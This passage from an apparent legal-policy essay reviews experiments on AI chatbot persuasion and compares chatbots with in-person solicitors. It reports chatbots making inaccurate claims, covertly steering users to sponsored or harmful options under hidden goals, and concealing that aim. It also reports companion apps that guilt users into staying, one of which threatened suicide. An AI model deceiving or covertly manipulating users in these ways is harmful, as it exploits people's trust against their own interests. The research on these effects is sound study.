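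The more persuasive chatbots tended to be less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of two professionals, judged 81 per cent of all claims accurate. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78 per cent under other instructions to 62 per cent when the model was told to concentrate on facts. The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points and contained an average of 22 claims each, nearly 30 per cent of them inaccurate.

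### Debaters, canvassers and a £1 donation

A regulator comparing a chatbot with a live solicitor will also want to know how well it persuades compared with skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited several groups of human persuaders and offered most of them prizes of up to £1,000. Participants discussed British political issues in typed chat with one of these people or with an AI, without being told which.

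| Persuader | Preparation | Change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week with the issues, after a typical career of 10,000 conversations | 6.9 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research on issues they chose | 8.3 |
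| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to provide information | 13 to 14, depending on the analysis |

No individual debater or online worker had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

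The last experiment measured behaviour instead of opinion. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI about a neutral subject. Each participant then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity.

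Compared with the neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 per cent of the bonus, or about 21p. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 per cent of the bonus, or about 7p. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, although the canvassers' figure could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 per cent. More people donated after talking with the AI, and those who did gave more.

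The money was real, but the amount was very small and participants had only just received it. The canvassers also had to type, although their usual work depends on meeting people, and the experiments on favours suggest that people are much less persuasive by text than in person. The result shows that AI beats professional fundraisers at text chat, but not whether it would beat them if they could canvass in person.

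It is also unclear whether people donated because of the facts they were given. The researchers instructed Claude to explain what a gift would achieve. But when participants later rated their partners, the AI outscored the canvassers most on two familiar sales techniques: getting participants to plan how they would give and moving them from small commitments to larger ones. However, participants rated the AI higher on every technique in the questionnaire, so their answers may mostly reflect a general feeling that it had convinced them.

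### Whether a chatbot adapts or simply says more

A chatbot can answer the particular objection a reader raises, and it can also say far more than fits in 200 words. The 2025 experiment compared a short message with a long conversation, so it could not separate the effects of these two advantages. If a chatbot persuades only because it says more, a long advertising brochure might persuade just as well, and American law generally protects brochures.

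Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to an answer in 2026 by making the AI match the length and pace of elite debaters' replies. Normally, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and sent them in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The restricted AI still answered every message, and its conversations had as many exchanges as before, but it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

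Both versions could adapt to the participant, so the 4.2-point difference between them must have come from the AI saying more or saying it faster. Participants' ratings support the first explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of how well it understood them or how enjoyable it was. But the experiment changed length and speed together, and someone who waits a minute and a half for each reply also has more time to think of a counterargument.

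Adaptation may still explain part of the gap between a conversation and a static message. The slowed AI moved opinion by nearly ten points, more than the static messages did in 2025, though it used newer models and different issues. The conversations in the 2025 study also seem to have contained too few claims to explain the whole gap. At 0.30 points a claim, GPT-4o would have needed about ten more claims in conversation than in its message to produce the 2.94-point gap, but the average conversation across all models contained 5.6. This calculation is rough, since some models made more than 25 claims when told to use facts.

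A cleaner test would have one group talk with the chatbot while another group read what it had written to somebody else. The readers would get the same claims in the same words, but no answers to their own objections. If they changed their minds almost as much, the chatbot's ability to adapt its replies to each person would matter little.

### AI voices

All of these AI experiments used text, so they provide little evidence about a chatbot that telephones someone. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which participants talked with ChatGPT every day for four weeks, some by text and others through a neutral or expressive voice. The trial was about emotional support and whom people turn to with personal problems, and it did not test whether a voice could change someone's mind or sell them something.

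The experiments on people had mixed results. Telephone calls did much better than email, but only slightly better than live chat in the one experiment that tested both calls and chat. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a recent study in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages.

Speech might even reduce AI's advantage over human persuaders, because a human caller can talk just as fast. At an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute, either would take two minutes to say a 294-word reply. But someone on the telephone cannot reread a claim while considering it. A trial that presented the same AI arguments by voice and by text, then asked participants to make a decision, would help settle whether the law should treat AI calls more strictly than AI chats.

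### Hidden persuasion in ordinary use

Participants in most of these experiments were paid for their attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot they had built. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally over the next eight weeks. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

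The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary within the group). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have shifted about 1 per cent of voters and the open conversation 21 per cent.

The main obstacle was a lack of opportunities to persuade, as only about 3.4 per cent of conversations in the hidden-persuasion group mentioned basic income. After five weeks, just a third of that group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40 per cent of the group never encountered it.

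But the scarcity of openings doesn't fully explain the small effect. Even among people who received at least one hidden argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings received over twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded. A passing mention is also much weaker than a conversation about the subject. In a typical hidden attempt, the sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

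Timing may exaggerate the difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some people in the hidden group had last seen an argument weeks earlier. Among people in the hidden group who had given the chatbot a chance to argue in the final 24 hours, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the group's overall figure but still far below the open conversation's 0.36. These people were not randomly chosen, so Velez and colleagues warn against treating the 0.099 figure as causal.

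Users rated the secretly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they did not use it less during the eight weeks. A company might accept this drawback, particularly if its customers would find it inconvenient to leave.

The experiment is reassuring about an assistant that occasionally slips an opinion into an unrelated conversation, but less so about a sales agent. A homeowner who clicks on a roofer's advertisement has already chosen the subject, so the chatbot can talk about roofs from the start. Their conversation resembles the open one in the experiment, except that she wants to buy something and may lose money. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* studies this kind of setting, using sponsored books.

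Getting her to start the conversation remains difficult and expensive. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion would cost a political campaign between $48 and $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is not dramatic. Uninvited contact, such as an AI telephone call, is one way around the problem, as it was for Ohralik.

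### Information or pressure

If AI persuades by providing facts, a regulator seems to have little reason to object. Suppose the homeowner decides to buy after the roofer's chatbot tells her how long her shingles should last, what hail does to them and what her insurance covers. The chatbot has given her reasons she can examine and reject. A law that kept those reasons from her would have the same drawback that Justice Marshall saw in the ban on solicitation by lawyers.

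This defence is much weaker if many of the facts are wrong, because participants could not tell. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship to participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with a feeling of having learned a lot. People can reject bad reasons only if they can recognise them, and a 14-minute conversation with a stranger evidently did not give participants a way to do that.

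But the law already forbids sellers to deceive people in letters as well as in conversation. False claims would justify stricter rules for chatbots only if they were harder to detect in chats than in letters, for example because no regulator or competitor sees a private chat. Powell raised this concern about live solicitation, but it may be easier to address when a chatbot's operator keeps full transcripts.

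It is also uncertain whether the false claims caused the persuasion. In one test in the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no significant extra effect after controlling for the total number of claims. False claims apparently worked about as well as true ones. A seller required to be accurate would therefore lose little persuasive power per claim, although it might have fewer claims to make.

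The number of claims could still amount to pressure. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several reasons why more claims might persuade more people. Each claim may contribute a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular reader. In either case she is responding to reasons. But she may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without assessing any of them. The AI's long, instant replies may also leave her less chance to think of objections, and limiting someone's chance to reflect is part of what makes influence undue pressure.

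The follow-up in September 2026 provides some evidence against this. Opinions that people form without much thought usually fade sooner, but the AI's effect did not fade faster than that of the slower human persuaders. Over five to ten months, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's effect kept at least as large a share of its original size, although the human figure was too close to zero for a precise comparison. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

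The homeowner could protect herself from a flood of claims by leaving the chat open and calling another roofer. The participants had little reason to do anything similar for a political opinion or a £1 bonus. She has $14,000 at stake, but the chatbot may be telling her that the discount ends at midnight. A chatbot that made thirty accurate claims and kept the offer open for a week would give her time to consider them, while one that made the same claims with a deadline could overwhelm her. An experiment that measured her opinion only at the end of the conversation would count both chatbots as equally successful. It would be more useful to measure whether the claims still persuaded her after she had spent a day checking them.

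## Checking what chatbots do when they have something to gain

Ohralik stood to collect a third of whatever the two young women recovered, but in most experiments on AI persuasion, nobody earned anything when a participant changed her mind about politics. Researchers can imitate an operator's financial interest by telling a model to favour certain products and then seeing what people choose.

### One sponsored book in five

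In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so these were on average no better or worse than the others. Someone unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

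One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other groups talked with a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions and what they told participants about it.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books | Change in the share keeping their book once they knew, in points |
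|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself to how often people chose sponsored options. Those choices rose sharply only when the researchers instructed the model to sell, and all five models sold about equally well. Regulators therefore have more reason to examine a chatbot's instructions than its conversational format.

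The models chose their own persuasion tactics. They praised sponsored books almost every time, connected them to tastes the reader had mentioned and described them in 67 more words on average. They also attached warnings to the other books or dismissed them in a flat sentence. Disparaging the other books predicted that a reader would choose a sponsored book better than anything the models said in its favour, although praise was so common that the researchers could hardly measure its effect. These findings are correlations, and readers who were easy to persuade might also have prompted the models to use more of these tactics.

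Claims that contradicted the catalogue were rare, but plausible claims that nobody could check against it, such as those about a book's cultural importance, were much more common. A law against false advertising would cover some of these claims, but it is hard to see how it would cover a lukewarm description of a rival's product.

Salvi and colleagues also asked participants not to look up the books online. This limited outside influences on the results, but it meant that participants in the chat groups got most of their information from the chatbot. The effect would probably be smaller on a shopper at home, who can read reviews online.

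### Whether readers stood by their choice

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which could be due to chance.

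Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots really convinced people. Someone pushed into a book she did not want should have taken the dollar, but people who had talked to a persuading chatbot kept their books as often as people who had used the search page. Most of those who kept their book also did so after learning about the promotion. This is evidence that the chatbots were not coercive. Holbert's family, by contrast, rejected Ohralik's agreement the next day.

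The evidence is weaker than it looks. Around two-thirds of participants, including most people in every group, preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so being steered to one did readers little harm, whereas an advertiser might pay to promote something overpriced or second-rate. The chatbot's praise may also have made a poorly matched book seem more valuable than it was, since participants had read only the description when they decided.

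The accuracy figures in the table are low mainly because few people noticed any bias, and the researchers scored everyone who noticed none as zero. In the group with the openly persuasive chatbot, 22.3 per cent reported any bias, and this fell to 14.6 per cent when the model had instructions to hide it. People who did notice usually identified the right books.

A person who does not realise she is hearing a sales pitch has no reason to be on guard. This danger is greater with a general assistant that secretly favours a sponsor than with a roofer's own chatbot, because a homeowner knows that the roofer wants to sell her a roof.

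### What labels change

Telling people about the promotion helped little, if at all. The warning and the "Sponsored" labels reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of about ten points, so it could have missed a smaller effect. They also tested the labels on new participants in February and compared their choices with those of a group from January.

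Oddly, people who could see the labels identified promoted books only 35.1 per cent of the time. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants saw the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that openly announced promotions did not count as bias. If so, the figure understates how many understood the labels. Even so, learning the full story afterwards put off as many of them as it did in the groups that had received no warning.

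Labels that only identify the speaker as a machine do even less. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message about a public policy. It persuaded them about equally well whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert, or left it unlabelled.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found the same for conversations. They had 1,500 British adults chat about a policy with an AI that argued for it. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, and by 13.1 with a prominent label and a banner identifying the chatbot as AI. The label probably told people what they already knew, since at least 98 per cent of every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers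 to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI.

A third group saw a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions: the position it would argue for, the method it would use and the order to conceal its aim. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, about half as much. These participants argued back more and considered the conversation more manipulative. They stayed slightly longer rather than leaving early.

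Even specific warnings do not always work. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those who saw the banner trusted the chatbot a little less, but the warning did not reliably make them less sure they had been right or more willing to make amends.

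Disclosure worked for the political campaign but not for the books or the personal conflicts, perhaps because the campaign's card was much more detailed than a label. The card also revealed an order to hide something, which could make anyone suspicious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed everything together, so they cannot tell which part mattered. A seller whose instructions contained no order to hide anything might lose less by publishing them. People may also be more resistant to a campaign that wants their political support than to a shop that recommends a novel, and they like to hear that they were right in a quarrel.

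None of these experiments showed shoppers a seller's actual instructions. The evidence so far gives some reason to think that revealing them would help buyers, but little reason to rely on labels such as "AI" or "Sponsored".

### Hidden goals in money and personal problems

The sponsored books were harmless, but the chatbot in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had a bad option to promote. The researchers gave 233 people hypothetical problems, each with one sensible answer and three harmful ones. In the shopping problems, a fictional customer wanted a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or a clothes website. One harmful option resembled an online scam, another cost more than she could afford, and the third looked cheap but locked her into a subscription that eventually exceeded her budget. The personal problems included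 a conflict with a close friend, with harmful answers such as blaming oneself.

Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten messages with a version of GPT-4o and then rated the options again. A neutral version tried to help. A manipulative version had a hidden target option and scored 100 points for steering the participant to it, 50 for another harmful option and none for the sensible one. Another manipulative version had the same target and scoring, plus a list of psychological tactics.

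In the shopping problems, participants switched to a harmful option about 60 per cent of the time with either manipulative version. They did so much less often with the neutral version, though the paper gives the rate as 35.8 per cent in its abstract and 28.3 per cent in its results. In the personal problems, participants switched to a harmful option 42.3 per cent of the time with the hidden target alone, 41.5 per cent with the list of tactics and 12.8 per cent with the neutral version.

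The list of tactics therefore had no measurable added effect, although it may have made the chatbot's ulterior motive easier to notice. In the shopping problems, 28.9 per cent of people who talked to the version with the list mentioned signs of such a motive, compared with 13.2 per cent for the version without it. Most people considered both versions helpful.

This was a small study, and participants chose for an imaginary customer with imaginary money, which makes a chatbot's advice easy to accept. Even with the neutral version, participants made a harmful switch in more than a quarter of shopping cases, so GPT-4o was not a very good adviser to begin with.

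Google DeepMind ran a much larger study of its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, with bonus money at stake. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked with the model about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Others read a static message in the form of one-sided information cards. One version of the model had a covert goal and instructions not to deceive anyone. Another also had instructions to use manipulative tactics such as fear, guilt and false urgency.

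The model did best in finance. Participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a real bonus of about a dollar on their strategy. Both versions of the model reversed more people's preferences than the cards did and got more people to stake the bonus. The two versions did not differ significantly. On public policy, the model got more people to say they would sign a petition but did not significantly increase donations. On supplements, it had no clear advantage in getting people to spend their bonus, and the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences people already had.

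A chatbot that does well in one market may therefore do badly in another, so a regulator should be cautious about applying the finance result to roofs or subscriptions. The result for supplements may have been weak because the cards on that subject looked like customer reviews and were unusually persuasive, while participants found the model repetitive.

Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, and found them in 30.3 per cent of replies when the researchers had asked for them and in 8.8 per cent when they had not. Using more tactics did not reliably make the chatbot more persuasive, and people who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds. Together with the results from Sabour and colleagues, this suggests that deleting manipulative tactics from a sales agent's instructions would leave much of its influence intact,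 because much of that influence comes from the goal it is given.

### Companion apps and the long goodbye

The owners of companion apps gain when users stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what six popular apps do when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving.

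Five of the apps discouraged the user from leaving in 37.4 per cent of their replies. They used guilt, complaints about leaving so soon, hints of something interesting to come or descriptions of grabbing the user's arm. The share ranged from 13.5 per cent at Chai to 59 per cent at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, did this in none of its 200 replies, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without delaying them. The audit does not establish that the other companies planned the replies that discouraged leaving, since a language model could have learned clingy behaviour from stories in its training data, and some of the apps host characters that users create.

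The researchers then had 1,161 American adults talk with a companion chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and send a farewell. When Jessie replied with an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When it replied "I exist solely for you, remember?" and pleaded with them not to leave, they stayed for 42 seconds. The most effective reply was a hook: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." After it, people stayed for 98 seconds and sent another 3.6 messages, compared with 0.2 after the ordinary goodbye. In a second experiment, the hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

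Curiosity explained much of the hook's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after every kind of manipulative reply. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and neither did guilt, even after the reply designed to cause it. This is better evidence of pressure than the book experiment, because these people had said they wanted to leave.

The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent answered courteously. One person, whose chatbot companion had described grabbing their arm, offered to return "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". This weakens the assumption that nobody feels rude closing a window on a chatbot, although the sample left out everyone who closed the window without replying.

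The delays were short, and nobody bought anything. Participants had just finished a paid task, and the researchers had told them when to say goodbye. The ordinary reply also ended the conversation, while the hook left it unfinished, so a harmless afterthought might have kept people talking for a while too. But if a companion chatbot can keep someone talking for another minute and a half, it has time to bring up a yearly subscription.

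Customers may not punish the most effective tactic, the hook. In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and said how they would react. Replies that used guilt or physical restraint made people more inclined to abandon the app and warn others about it, but the hook had neither effect.

Chen and Hiniker (2026) found similar behaviour in longer relationships, though they did not repeat the experiment. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, they interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and collected excerpts of their chats. Companions coaxed users to keep talking and said that they themselves needed care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. A study of 16 volunteers cannot show how common this is, but it does show that real users receive such replies.

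There is also evidence against the view that AI companions are inherently addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. However, a companion that is less habit-forming than a word game can still pester people who are trying to leave.

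### From instructed models to real sellers

Apart from the companion apps, all these chatbots persuaded people because researchers told them to. The experiments show what a seller could do with current or slightly older models, but not how often sellers do it.

Models seem to act against a customer's interests when the operator asks. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that in an earlier test of 23 models, most recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative after only mild encouragement from the operator. The flight test involved no human shoppers, but it fills a gap left by the book experiment, where the sponsored product was no worse than the rest. The newer paper largely reproduced the result and found that a short request for a table defeated the sponsored recommendation in the 12 models it tested. This helps buyers who suspect something, but the book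 experiment suggests that most will not.

Much of the advertising around AI systems is still closer to search-page advertising than to a chatbot that persuades people in conversation. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Google fills the advertising space in its AI search summaries from businesses' existing campaigns. In the book experiment, such placement moved choices by only a few points. A Sponsored Agent in ChatGPT is closer to the chatbot that persuaded 61.2 per cent of readers, because it talks to the user on a seller's behalf, but the user can see who the seller is.

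The results could be biased in either direction. People may let a chatbot choose a $7 book because a mistake hardly matters, and the homeowner would probably look harder at a $14,000 roof. But a real advertiser would promote products that suited the customer instead of picking them at random. Leonard's companion also had two months of conversation to draw on, while most of these participants used their chatbot once.

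## Comparing a chatbot with a live solicitor, reason by reason

Some writers compare a persuading chatbot to a salesperson, and others compare using one to reading.

### A salesperson or something to read

Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, describes the chatbot as a kind of thermostat, which measures the temperature of a house, compares it with a target and adjusts the heating until the two match. Here the user takes the place of the house, and the target is whatever a sponsor wants her to buy or believe. The chatbot makes an argument, observes her reaction, adjusts its next argument and repeats. Rosenberg admits that people usually call this a conversation, and that good salespeople do it too. He is the chief scientist at Unanimous AI and applied for a patent on conversational advertising in 2005.

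Rosenberg disputes the view that chatbots are safe because they only produce text, saying that companies are moving to voices and realistic faces. Others point out that human sellers already read emotions and adapt, and he answers that software will do it better. With a camera, it could detect a customer's fleeting expressions, pupil size and changes in facial blood flow. It could also remember which arguments had worked on her before.

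Rosenberg's reply about voices has held up, since ChatGPT's voice mode can now listen and speak at the same time. His reply about perception is still mostly a forecast. A typed chatbot cannot see the customer, so it may have less evidence of her mood than a salesperson on her doorstep. In the British political experiments, AI seemed to persuade mainly by making many factual claims, and using personal details about the listener added little. Those experiments did not isolate the effect of adjusting to a person's replies, which is the part of the loop that worries Rosenberg most.

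Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, treats the chatbot user as a reader in *AI + 1A*. He argues that what matters is her ability to receive information and make up her own mind, whether the information was produced by a communist or a machine. He criticises a Michigan bill on chatbots and children for treating the power to persuade as a reason to suppress speech. But a chatbot, unlike a pamphlet, can answer the reader's objections. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, questions the comparison with a library or bookshop partly because a chatbot responds to each user. His paper is about protecting children, but this difference applies to adults too.

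A chatbot can resemble a salesperson in some ways and a book in others. Justice Powell's seven reasons for treating Ohralik's visits differently from an advertisement let us separate the two sets of similarities.

### 1. The solicitor wants an answer at once

A chatbot answers each objection within seconds and never has to leave for another appointment, but its speed does not force the homeowner to decide quickly. She can stop typing for a week, then return to the roofer's chatbot and reread its last message, whereas a salesperson will not stay in her home while she thinks it over.

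This reason therefore applies less to an ordinary typed chatbot than to a visitor. The operator can restore the pressure by setting a deadline, as Leonard's companion did when it offered him the yearly plan. A voice call restores some of the pressure even without a deadline, because the listener has to answer or hang up.

### 2. The listener hears only one side

The homeowner would find it awkward to call a rival roofer while a salesperson sat opposite her, but she can do it privately halfway through a conversation with a chatbot. She can also ask another company's chatbot whether $14,000 is a fair price.

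She may not realise that she needs to, since most readers in the sponsored-book experiment noticed no bias. Arguing with the chatbot may not help either. MIT Sloan, a business school, describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to check a language model's advice on a business case. The more they challenged it, the more strongly it defended its original answer, even when that answer was wrong.

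This reason is much weaker when a chatbot leaves the user free to consult others. It is strong again when the chatbot discourages her from consulting them, as Leonard's companion did by suggesting that his daughter might not understand. Even Barthold would accept some regulation here. He thinks a carefully written law on professional advice could forbid deception that makes people rely on a chatbot, such as telling a user to take a drug without consulting a doctor.

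### 3. The solicitor is a trained persuader

AI has been more persuasive than elite debaters and professional fundraisers in typed conversation, so this reason applies to a chatbot at least as strongly as to most salespeople. But Powell also worried that people would trust a lawyer whether or not the lawyer deserved it.

*The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI, in which users trust an agent that appears supportive while it pursues goals that conflict with their own. Possible harms include covert advertising and political propaganda.

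This trust can develop quickly. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, participants chatted with an AI partner and a human partner for seven days. They trusted the AI more and were more likely to try an app at the AI's request. Scammers depend on a false identity, though, so a labelled sales agent might be trusted less.

The digital-rights group EFF objects that seeing a chatbot as a person "gives the technology too much credit" and hides the human choices behind its words. EFF makes this point in defence of free speech, but it also suggests that the persuader, and so the one to hold responsible, is the company that chose the model and wrote its instructions. Powell noted in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion that solicitation by a lawyer's agents would cause much the same problems as solicitation by the lawyer.

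This reason holds for chatbots but, as *Shapero* showed, it could not justify a ban by itself.

### 4. The listener is injured, distressed or inexperienced

Ohralik heard about the car crash by chance and had to go and find the victims. Users tell a companion chatbot about a death or a debt themselves, often when it is troubling them most, and the operator may store what they say.

On the other hand, most people who ask a shopping agent about vacuum cleaners are not in distress. A text chatbot can also fail to detect distress, as the Oregon State Bar recognised. If McClintock had typed a calm question about her claim while lying in traction, her message would have looked like any other customer's.

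The strength of this reason depends mainly on what the service is for. It is strong for companion chatbots and for any service aimed at accident victims, and weak for most shopping. The stored information could also protect users. If a chatbot can use its record of Leonard's bereavement to comfort him, its operator could instruct it not to sell him anything that night.

### 5. The approach is an uninvited intrusion

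Unlike a visitor, a chatbot is usually easy to look away from. But Lachman (2026) points out in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* that people can walk away from a used-car salesman partly because they know he wants to make a sale. Being able to close the chat window protects a user only if she realises she might want to close it.

People may also feel less awkward about refusing a machine. Thayer argues that the fear of being judged is much weaker, or absent, when someone is talking only to a robot. Holthöwer and van Doorn (2022), in *Robots do not judge*, tested this in five experiments on embarrassing situations, such as buying a product customers would rather keep private. Customers felt less judged by a service robot than by a person, but this made them more willing to accept what it offered. They felt more judged when the robot was human-like. The experiments used service robots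 rather than chatbots, but the results suggest that removing embarrassment can help a seller as well as a buyer.

De Freitas and colleagues examined how people end conversations with three chatbots. Users said goodbye in only 12 to 23 per cent of conversations, so most apparently just left. But goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and in some of the longest more than half of users did so. The people most involved with a chatbot may therefore be the least likely to leave without saying goodbye.

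#### What opening a chat invites

A homeowner who clicks on a roofer's advertisement should expect a sales pitch, because she has made most of the choices that Powell thought protected a client who seeks out a lawyer. If she instead asks a general AI assistant how to stop a leak, she has chosen when to have the conversation but not which roofer to hear about, and she may not be thinking of hiring one.

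Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that a tenant who asks a chatbot about her legal rights is engaged in "autonomous information-seeking", and that the government injures her as well as the company if it restricts the answer. This is a good argument for letting her have the answer, but it does not show that she also asked for a sales pitch. She might welcome a sentence about a lawyer who would write to her landlord for $200 without wanting the chatbot to mention the lawyer again after she says no.

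Rosenberg (2026) argues that AI agents should not use a feedback loop to talk people into anything they did not explicitly ask for help with. Even when people do ask, he would allow this only for medical, health and educational purposes, with consent in each case. He would also prefer to outlaw conversational advertising altogether.

His limits on what a user may request go too far. A homeowner who asks a roofer's chatbot why she should pay $14,000 wants it to make its case, and so does someone who asks an AI to debate politics with her. In *Worried About AI?*, Rosenberg also proposes a ban on using real-time human feedback to persuade. Read literally, the ban could stop the roofer's chatbot from offering monthly payments when the homeowner says the price is too high.

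But his basic idea, that people consent only to what they ask for, is sound. A user who opens a chat invites answers about the subject she raises, from the party she believes she is talking to. She hasn't agreed to let a hidden sponsor answer instead, or to let the chatbot keep selling after she refuses. When Leonard wrote that he couldn't sleep, he invited company, not a seven-minute attempt to sell him a subscription. An occasional plain notice of the price would be reasonable, since he uses a free plan from a business.

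#### When the chatbot writes first

If the chatbot starts the conversation, the user has not chosen the seller, the subject or the time, but she can still ignore a typed message as easily as a letter. Barthold cites *Martin v. Struthers* (1943), in which the Supreme Court protected a woman who went door to door with leaflets for the Jehovah's Witnesses. The Court held that the town could not decide for householders whether to receive such visitors. By the same reasoning, the state should let people decide whether to hear from a chatbot.

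The comparison has limits. Martin was distributing religious leaflets, and she could visit only one house at a time. A law firm's chatbot could write to thousands of accident victims on the same morning and keep talking to everyone who replied.

A chatbot's message differs from a letter most in the reply it invites. A question like "Are you all right after the accident?" prompts a polite answer, which gives the chatbot an opening to sell. A message from a companion chatbot is even harder to ignore, because the user may think of the chatbot as a friend.

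The intrusion is therefore strongest when an AI voice calls a stranger and weaker when a chatbot sends the first text. It is weakest when the user starts the chat, as long as the chatbot keeps to what she asked about and accepts a refusal.

### 6. The solicitor has a financial interest in the answer

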